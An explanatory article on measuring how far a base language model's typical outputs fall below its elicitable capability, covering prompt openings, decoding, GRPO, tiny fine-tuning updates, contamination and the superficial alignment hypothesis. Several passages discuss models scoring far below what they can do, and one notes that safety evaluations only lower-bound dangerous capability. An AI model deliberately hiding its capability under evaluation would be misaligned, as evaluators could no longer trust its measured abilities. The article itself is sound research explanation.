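# Measuring the gap between a base model's typical outputs and its elicitable capability

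## What is the difference between what a base model usually writes and what it can do?

A base model is a large language model that has been pretrained on text but has had no later training (post-training), such as the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. In pretraining, the model's only task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and an optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that predicts text can also write it, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), by repeatedly drawing a token from the predicted distribution and adding it to the text. To ask a base model a question, a user writes text that an answer would naturally continue.

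One setting matters whenever a model writes by sampling. The network produces a raw score z for each token, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), with the sum running over all tokens j

At temperature T = 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Lowering T shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A low temperature therefore produces more likely text, which is better only where the people who wrote the training data were usually right.

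A base model's typical output (what it writes under an ordinary default prompt and sampling setting) can fall well short of the best it can write. Its training data includes text by both experts and beginners, and the earlier part of a document usually shows which kind of author is writing. If the model predicted an expert's solution at the end of a beginner's homework, that would be a prediction error, and pretraining would correct it.

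A language model may write worse code than it is able to. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, wrote buggier code when its prompt contained examples with subtle bugs than when the examples were clean. The difference grew with model size, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The likely reason, given in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), is that bugs tend to be followed by more bugs in the training data, so a model imitates the data better by continuing with bugs. Another possible explanation is that unusual prompts make the model's output worse, though buggy code is not unusual in public repositories.

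*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) tested several open code models on examples from a collection of 16,899 one-statement Java bugs, each paired with its fix. The models continued each file from just before the faulty line, and they wrote the buggy line far more often than the fix. The study also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two versions. The lowest and highest token probabilities in the line consistently favoured the fix, but other measures did not, and one reversed when only the bug had appeared in the training data. The result is therefore only a hint of unused ability.

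Chess gives cleaner evidence, because ratings measure skill and an engine can grade every move. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models only to predict the next character in 16 million human games written as text. The larger model won 69.6% of its games against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, but only 16.7% when each game began from a board scrambled by 20 random moves. Karvonen then computed a "skill vector", roughly the difference between the model's internal activity in games between strong players and in games between weak ones, and added it to the activity while the model played. This raised the win rate to 43.2% from scrambled boards, but only to 72.3% from the normal starting position. One explanation he offers is that 20 random moves resemble weak play, so the model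 predicts more of it.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network (not a text model) that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make, mistakes included. They picked positions where the model blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Retraining only the last layer, 8.2% of the parameters, raised best-move accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The result shows that a model can score very low on problems it is able to solve, but the size of the jump is little evidence about chess in general, because the researchers chose positions that the model could already solve at another setting.

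### The same weights, different scores

Most of the evidence for language models comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Three benchmarks appear often. GSM8K contains school-level word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection taken from American high-school competitions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder contest whose answers are all integers from 0 to 999. Its two papers each year have 30 problems in total, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and small score differences mean little. Unless stated otherwise, scores are pass@1, the average chance that a single sampled answer is correct.

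*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the experimenter supplies the first two tokens of a reply and the base model Olmo-3-7B writes the rest. One easy example problem is to find how many students attend a school if the 834 who take music make up two thirds of it (1,251). If the reply opens with the word "Answer", the model gives a short answer with little or no working. If it opens with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", the model works through the problem. Across MATH-500, the second opening raises the model's score from 42% to 78% with no change to the weights. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scores 75%.

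The arithmetic behind this is simple. Write c for the opening of a reply to problem x. The model's ordinary score is an average over all the openings it might produce:

P(correct | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(correct | x, c), with the sum running over openings c

A model may be likely to succeed after a particular opening but seldom produce it, so Wang and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do. The two tokens contain no mathematics, so they cannot have supplied the ability. Longer replies alone do not explain the gain, because some other openings produced replies about twice as long and scored below the model's unaided level. However, the researchers found no effective opening for another base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They also traced the effect to the training data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the last phase of Olmo's pretraining. Today's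 base models have often been trained on a good deal of text that resembles worked solutions.

The wording around the question matters as much as the start of the reply. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented the MATH-500 problems in four ways to two Qwen2.5-Math base models, using greedy decoding and allowing up to 3,000 tokens per answer.

| How the question was put | 1.5B model | 7B model |
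|---|---|---|
| As a dialogue with an assistant that reasons between tags | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| In Qwen's chat format, with an instruction to reason step by step | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| After four worked examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| The bare question | 61.8% | 69.0% |

An evaluator who had tried only the first format would have concluded that the larger model could do no competition mathematics. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in pretraining, which would make a bare question the most familiar of the four prompts. The bare question worked less well for Llama and DeepSeek models, which were more likely to give any answer when the question was put in the dialogue format.

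Worked examples in a prompt may sometimes teach a base model a task, but they can also help by showing it what sort of text should follow. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) reports an experiment in which GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, translated some French sentences without any examples and was then given those translations, mistakes included, as the examples for a second round. The quality of French-to-English translation rose from 25.49 to 31.75 on BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation. GPT-3 had written the translations itself, so the examples must have helped mainly in the second way. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) reports a compatible result: on the same kind of task, a prompt with just the names of the two languages and a colon beat a prompt with ten examples.

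### Defining the gap

Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show an ability it already has. To measure how much ability the typical output hides, one has to fix a default way of running the model, d, and a class E of elicitation methods within a stated budget of examples, samples or computing time. With S for the score on a benchmark,

gap = (highest S(e) for any method e in E) − S(d)

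The first term is the model's elicitable capability relative to E. For the smaller Qwen model, if E consists of the four prompts in the table, the gap is 40.6 points when the default is the dialogue format and 11.4 points when it is four worked examples. Neither figure is the true gap, because the gap depends on the choice of default. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, states more generally that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation used is only a claim about a testing configuration.

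The budget also matters, because fine-tuning on a million solved problems would raise almost any model's score without showing that the model had the ability all along. The 2021 Codex paper counted a model as capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or direct changes to the model could produce the performance, as long as the technique drew on latent ability and did not add any. That last condition is hard to check, but stating a budget at least lets readers judge how much a method could have taught the model.

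A high score is better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. If a model reliably solves hard problems after a two-token cue, it already had the ability, because the cue is too short to contain the solutions. If it fails, the cue may be at fault. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) shows that the two can differ in either direction, using the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It adds that language model researchers apply the distinction almost only to discount successes, and rarely to excuse failures. There is good reason to apply it to base models' failures too, because a base model may be unable to reply in the format a test requires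 and still, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, assign higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

Every measured gap is a lower bound, because experimenters try only some of the methods in a class and an untried prompt might have scored higher. Safety testers face the same problem when they look for dangerous abilities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour found in an assessment usually sets only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability.

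The bound holds only if the successes reflect the model's ability, though. The model may have memorised a benchmark's answers during pretraining, or guessed. And if researchers try a hundred prompts on 30 AIME problems and report the best score, part of that score will be luck. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their opening cue on 30 separate training problems, without looking at the correct answers. They kept the cue after which the model's repeated answers agreed most often.

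### The methods, and how GRPO works

Elicitation methods differ mainly in what they change. Prompting changes only the text before the answer. Altered decoding changes only the rule for choosing tokens, for instance to favour answers to which the model assigns a high overall probability. Repeated sampling draws many answers to the same problem and uses a verifier, a program or model that judges correctness, to find a good one. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the weights by continuing next-token training on example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also changes the weights, but it trains the model on its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check.

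The RLVR algorithm that recurs most often is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each training problem it goes through four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current model. DeepSeek used 64.
2. Score each answer. In RLVR the score is normally 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
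4. Adjust the weights so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and every token in an answer with a negative one becomes less likely, within limits on how far one update may move the model.

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only 1 of 64 is correct, its advantage is about +7.9. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes strongly. But if all 64 answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is the main reason to expect that a base model's existing successes limit what RLVR can achieve on a given problem. Researchers dispute how strict that limit is.

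DeepSeek's original GRPO run scored answers with a learned reward model instead of a rule and started from an instruction-tuned model, so it was not RLVR on a base model in the sense used here. Liu and colleagues showed that the standard GRPO formula divides by the length of each answer, which weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong answers and encourages them to grow. Longer reasoning after GRPO training is therefore not by itself a sign of better reasoning.

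### How likely must an answer be before the model "can" produce it?

Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) that a softmax over finite scores never outputs exactly zero, so without truncation, every finite text that the generation rules allow has some positive probability. In this literal sense, any base model "can" write a correct proof of any provable theorem. But this sense of "can" is useless in practice. If each token of a particular 300-token proof has a probability of one half, the whole proof has a probability of about 5 in 10⁹¹, and no practical amount of sampling will produce it.

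A useful definition of what a model can do needs a threshold. Wu and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the correct answers to a problem, since there are usually many ways to write a solution, and call the problem accessible if the total exceeds some small number ε. Nobody can compute that total directly for a real model, so in practice they draw n answers and record whether at least one passes the check. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, at least one will pass about 10% of the time in 100 draws and about 63% of the time in 1,000. When the chance per answer is far below 1/n, n draws will rarely include a success.

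A model's effective support is the set of problems it solves often enough for a success to appear within a stated number of samples. As Qu (2026) stresses in *Primitives and Paths*, this set depends on the decoding settings as well as the number of samples, and a problem with no observed success may still have a nonzero chance of being solved. Greedy decoding always returns the same text for a given problem, so it shrinks the set to the problems solved on that one attempt. With a large number of samples, some successes will be accidental when few answers are possible. For example, a program that picked AIME answers uniformly at random would hit the right integer at least once in 1,000 tries about 63% of the time.

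## How little training is enough to bring out a capability?

Fine-tuning can teach a new ability as well as bring out an old one, so a higher score after training is weak evidence about what the model could do before. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training the model very little. If a thousand examples, one practice problem or a change to a dozen parameters produces a large gain, the training seems unlikely to have taught the model much.

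### A thousand worked solutions

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained, on 817 hard mathematics problems with long, carefully chosen solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 79.4% to 94.8%. Fine-tuning the same model on 100,000 examples from a standard collection lowered its AIME score to 6.5%. They hypothesize that a few good demonstrations are enough to bring out reasoning once pretraining has supplied the knowledge, as the LIMA study of 2023 had claimed for chat behaviour. One comparison supports the part about pretraining, since an older Qwen model of the same size reached only about 10% on AIME after fine-tuning on the same 817 examples.

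In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model on 1,000 problems picked from a pool of 59,000, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% with a decoding rule that makes the model keep working when it would otherwise stop. Training on all 59,000 problems gave 53.3%, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave 36.7%, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

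The two studies report different starting scores, 16.5% and 26.7%, for the same weights on the same 30 problems. The difference can only come from how they ran and graded the test. Both gains are larger than this difference, so both remain whichever starting score is used, but the *LIMO* gain shrinks from 41 points to 30 when measured from the higher one.

It is harder to show that the training taught nothing. Much of the reasoning text came from stronger models, so the training was distillation. If each solution runs to 5,000 tokens, a thousand of them contain about as much text as forty novels, which is too little to cover the mathematics in AIME but enough to teach habits such as checking a result or trying a second approach. These experiments show that a well-prepared model learns long-form reasoning quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it could already reason this way before the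 training.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also include the problems and solutions from AIME 2024, which took place months before the model's release. The low starting scores do not rule this out, since fine-tuning might help a model recall an answer it had seen. Results in *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) give some reason to worry. They come from retesting several models that other groups had trained with RL from the same starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Open-RS3 had gained 20 points on AIME 2024 but only 3.3 on AIME 2025, which was held after the starting model came out. DeepScaleR had gained 13.3 points on AIME 2024 and 10.0 on AIME 2025.

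The first pattern could come from contamination, but it could also come from how checkpoints are selected. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 20 points is six problems, and when a developer keeps the checkpoint with the best score, some of that score is luck. The same caution applies to the best model in *Tina*, which went from 23.3% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 after RL that cost about $9 to reproduce. For *LIMO* and *s1*, the AIME 2024 scores alone don't show how much of the gain is recall.

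### One practice problem

RLVR offers less opportunity to teach the model new capabilities, because it supplies no worked solutions. According to *LIMR* (2025), RL on 1,389 well-chosen problems matched or beat RL on the full set of 8,523. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single problem.

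Training a model on a single math problem raised its score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on about 1,200 problems. Each training batch consisted of copies of the one problem, and the model generated several answers to each copy. In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind's speed. The pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds when the wind blows at 8 miles an hour, and the model has to find the wind speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, although the label used in training was 12.8.

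Most of that gain comes from a low starting score. The model reached 65.0% when the researchers rewarded it only for presenting its final answer in the required format, whether or not the answer was right. Liu and colleagues had got 61.8% from the same model without any training by giving it only the question. About 29 of the 37.6 points therefore come from a mismatch between the model and the test. This mismatch doesn't explain the remaining 8.6 points, or 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained on average across six mathematics benchmarks.

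Another doubt is whether Qwen models saw the test questions in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could complete MATH-500 questions from the first 60% of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On questions published after the Qwen model's release, its rate fell to zero. The pretraining data must have contained many of the MATH-500 questions, so higher scores on that benchmark, including the 8.6-point gain, may partly reflect better recall.

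In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training can improve a model's math scores even when the rewards are wrong or random. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The wrong-answer and random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

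Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to the limit that GRPO places on each update, which in practice favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The gain disappeared when they removed the limit. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so without the limit its effects on the model should cancel out on average. With the limit, training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to work through problems by writing Python code, which improves its answers even though nobody runs the code. The share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during this training.

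The random-reward result is good evidence of elicitation, because random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. But the result depends on the model already having a useful habit to strengthen, and the starting score was low here too. Training raised the model's score from just below 50% to about 71%, while Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same model without training by prompting it with only the question.

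*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested RLVR on randomly generated arithmetic problems that no pretraining set could have contained, and only correct rewards improved the model reliably. At least on arithmetic, then, neither contamination nor the effect of spurious rewards explains the gain from ordinary RLVR. The one-example result is less secure, because although it also appeared on a Llama model and so is not unique to Qwen, the gains there were smaller.

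Using only one problem can also still involve a lot of training. Each batch contains over a hundred copies of the problem, and the model gives several answers to each copy, so hundreds of training steps produce hundreds of thousands of graded answers. The test score kept rising long after the model had learned to solve the training problem almost every time.

### Thirteen numbers

Another way to limit what training can teach is to limit how much of the model it may change. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry. A low-rank adapter leaves the original matrix alone and adds a correction with far fewer adjustable numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank such adapters further with a method called TinyLoRA. It builds on two earlier methods:

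1. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) replaces a matrix W with W + AB. If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 1 adjusts 8,192. Over the whole of Llama-3-8B, that still comes to about 3 million.
2. LoRA-XS first breaks W into a ranked list of directions, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each direction pairs a pattern in the matrix's input with a pattern in its output. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest directions fixed, as matrices U, Σ and V, and trains only a small r-by-r grid R that recombines them: W + UΣRVᵀ. With r = 1, this takes one number per matrix.
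3. TinyLoRA builds the grid R from fixed random grids: R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ. Training adjusts only the u coefficients v.
4. Finally, many matrices share the same coefficients. Llama-3-70B has 560 matrices to adapt, so one number for each would make 560. If all of them share, the total falls to u, which can be as low as 1.

Each trained number scales a fixed set of small changes across many parts of the model.

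Morris and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train small adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. They went through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems three times and sampled four answers to each. They report that accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes, at two bytes each) and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same adapters reached only 83% and 84%, respectively.

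The starting score of 76% is hard to accept because another table in the same paper lists 88.2% for the untrained model on GSM8K and 76.0% for its smaller 3-billion-parameter relative. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured the untrained 7B model at 91.7% with greedy decoding, which would mean that a final score of 91% is not an improvement. Training up to 16 TinyLoRA parameters with GRPO changed their 91.7% score by at most 0.1 points. This was not an exact replication, because they trained on harder problems from MATH and shared coefficients across all the matrices.

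Morris and colleagues also trained the same model on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks. They took the untrained model's scores for this comparison from an earlier paper. The table shows their numbers beside the untrained scores that Kulkarni and colleagues measured with greedy decoding.

| Benchmark | Untrained, in Morris and colleagues | After training 13 numbers | Untrained, in Kulkarni and colleagues |
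|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 41.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 36.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 13.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| Average | 40.3% | 50.1% | 51.4% |

The two groups used different test set-ups, and the Minerva row suggests that their graders differ too, so the last column is not a strict control. But the headline average gain of ten points disappears when it is measured from the other group's scores for the starting model, which means it is not good evidence of what training 13 parameters can do.

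Decoding also accounts for much of the effect in base models. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-7B with sampling at temperature 1 and with greedy decoding. Without further training, it scored 64.9% on GSM8K when sampled and 88.0% when greedy. Training 256 numbers with GRPO added 15.6 points to the sampled score but only 0.2 to the greedy one. On MATH-500, the gains were 16.9 and 3.1 points. Lowering the temperature could therefore have achieved most of what the small update did, without any training.

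Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scores 41.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, partly because it often repeats itself until it runs out of room. Kulkarni and colleagues raised this score by 27.3 points by training just two numbers, and found that part of the gain came from stopping the repetition. They chose the numbers using Bayesian optimisation: they tried a setting, counted how many problems the model solved, and used a statistical model of the scores to choose the next setting. GRPO gained only 3.0 points with the same kind of two-number adapter, so the usual training method can miss a large gain that a small update can produce.

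The results outside the Qwen family are much weaker. With four or fewer trained numbers, GRPO changed the scores of base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families by at most 1.9 points. However, these models solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems, and in at least 90% of the groups of four answers, every answer received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The failure therefore reflects the difficulty of the training problems as much as the models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama could improve but needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They did not train an adapter with random rewards, so we don't know how much of their gain on Qwen depended on the rewards being correct.

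### Why supervised fine-tuning needs larger updates

Morris and colleagues found that SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL did to reach the same score. Both methods began from the same model, so this comparison does not depend much on the starting score, whereas the size of the gain does.

Their explanation is based on what the model has to absorb under each method. SFT raises the probability of every token in an example solution. Some of those tokens matter for getting the answer right, but many reflect the author's wording, layout or choice of variable names. Nothing in the training signal separates the two, so the update has to store both. In RL, the model learns only whether each of its k answers to a problem passed, which is at most k bits of information. Features that lead to correct answers are rewarded repeatedly, while irrelevant features appear about equally often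 in right and wrong answers, so their effects tend to cancel. A small update can then use its limited capacity for the features that matter.

This is a hypothesis, and another difference between the methods could explain the result. The model learned from someone else's solutions in SFT but from its own in RL. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs.

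Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the model with the adapter writes the answers and a stronger teacher gives feedback on every token. On mathematics problems, this earned about 10% more reward than direct RL with the same adapter and number of steps. Token-by-token feedback carries far more information than a pass or fail, so the result is some evidence that a rich signal does not in itself prevent a small update from working. SFT's difficulty with small updates may come mainly from making the model imitate unfamiliar text.

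### Can 26 bytes hold a skill?

As with Olmo-3's two-token opening, the argument that a small update reveals an existing ability is that the update is too small to contain the skill. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each make 208 bits, about as much storage as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little space to write down a method for solving word problems, let alone one for understanding English as well. The random grids in TinyLoRA contain no mathematics either, so an update that turns failure into success must have selected a skill already in the weights.

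The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it rules out one worry completely: an update that small cannot have memorised the answers to thousands of training problems. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how far accuracy on new problems from the same source can fall below accuracy on the training problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, the drop is at most

(1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

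where C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled per problem to measure accuracy. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems, a large n and 95% confidence, the limit is about 10 points. A LoRA adapter with millions of numbers would get no useful guarantee from the same formula. The guarantee does not help with contamination, though, because a model can recall answers from pretraining on new problems as easily as on old ones.

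The argument leaves out the work of finding the update. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, their correct answers and 90,000 graded attempts. For each adapter size, the researchers tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, or nearly 1.9 million attempts in total. The rewards from a single run could carry up to 90,000 bits, of which the final update kept 208. The size of an update measures what training left behind, not how much information or computing it took to find it.

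Zhu and colleagues use this deliberately. They first trained a large LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary RLVR, using between about 440,000 and 2.5 million tasks in each of four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then distilled the result into a TinyLoRA adapter and rounded each of its numbers to one of five values. The small adapter kept 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy. This extends the finding beyond mathematics, but a short update found through a long search does not mean that the training was short. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) likewise count the length of the final program, not the procedure that produced it.

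A short update can prove that an ability was already in the weights without showing that anyone could have brought it out easily. The update is like the password to a file. The password may be only a few characters long, and it contains none of the file's text, so the text must have been there before. But someone without the password could not have read the file, and guessing it might take longer than writing the text again. The elicitation budget therefore has to include the search for the update as well as its size.

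The search sometimes needs few graded answers. Averaged over four model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Kulkarni and colleagues' method passed GRPO's final greedy accuracy after about 2,000 graded answers, not counting an initial round of trial settings, while GRPO had used 101,000. The gains were small, though. By the end of its full run, the method had added 2.6 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH-500.

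A search can also show a gain where there is none. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method with four trained numbers predicted an improvement of 2.3 points on the training problems, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.0. The score for each trial setting had a standard error of about 3 points, so picking the best of several hundred tends to select one that is high by chance.

The behavior that the update selects also matters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mostly teach the model to write longer answers, which helps with mathematics and takes little information to specify. Stopping a repetition loop is a similar change, as is the two-token opening that gets Olmo-3 to work through a problem. A few parameters shared across the whole model can change a general habit but cannot encode separate instructions for each type of problem.

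That may be why tiny updates recover some gains more fully than others. In Morris and colleagues' paper, full fine-tuning with RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over six benchmarks from 37.2% to 59.5%. Training just 196 parameters raised it to 43.7%, and training 392 raised it to 52.8%. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the six, training 392 parameters raised the score from 13.3% to 26.7%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 40.0%. The rest of the gain may require more information than a few hundred parameters can hold, or training may have missed better values for them.

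## Does later training teach only style, as the superficial alignment hypothesis says?

Before the reasoning experiments, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned the argument from small amounts of training into a general claim about post-training, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment (here, post-training a model to act as a helpful assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, a base model can continue a forum quarrel, a legal notice or a patient explanation, and on this view post-training mostly gets it to write the patient explanation.

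If later training teaches only style, a small set of examples should be enough to teach it. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-65B on 1,000 prompts with answers and called the result LIMA. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

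Ties count in LIMA's favour in these figures, so the raters preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. The larger problem is that the prompts typically asked for things like parenting advice, a recipe or a travel plan, which a base model of that size already has enough knowledge to provide. The experiment shows that 1,000 examples can produce answers that people like, but it does not test whether post-training can teach new capabilities, because these prompts did not require any.

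### Aligning a model with a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base models with their post-trained versions token by token. The post-trained model answered a question with greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted how highly it ranked the post-trained model's choice of token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and were most common near the start of an answer.

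These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. At every step, the base model is given the chat model's answer so far, and once a text reads like an assistant's answer, a good predictor will continue it as one. The two-token opening that helped Olmo-3 works in the same way. Some tokens also matter more than others. A 200-token answer would still contain about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and one wrong digit is enough to make a calculation wrong.

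Lin and colleagues then tried prompting base models instead of training them further. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every question, with general instructions and three sample answers in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while its developer's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt and 4.67 after its developer's post-training. The smaller Llama-2-7B rose from 2.90 to 4.33, just short of its chat version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues warned that coding, mathematics and work as an interactive agent might still need training.

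The result was weaker when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated it on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for post-trained GPT-4. Part of the second-turn drop came from the prompt, whose examples all ended after one answer. Using two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but its post-trained version scored 7.73.

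Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's performance came from its decoding settings, which were greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with those settings and no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the post-trained version. The examples seem to have added mostly style. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 without examples, 6.95 with them, and 6.83 when the prompt contained the sample answers but not their questions.

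So a prompt can recover much of what post-training does for conversation. The remaining gap could come from ability that post-training added or from ability that a better prompt would have brought out.

### Why raters and benchmarks disagree

The early support for the hypothesis came almost entirely from people or models judging whole answers. A model can be rated highly this way even when it lacks the capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small base models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge and coding, the fine-tuned models were no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and raters without the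 expertise or time to check the content missed the errors.

This finding means we cannot conclude from good ratings that a base model already had ChatGPT's abilities. But it also fits the hypothesis, since broad fine-tuning changed the model's style and left its knowledge about the same. Narrow training was the exception. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in one factual benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark rose sharply.

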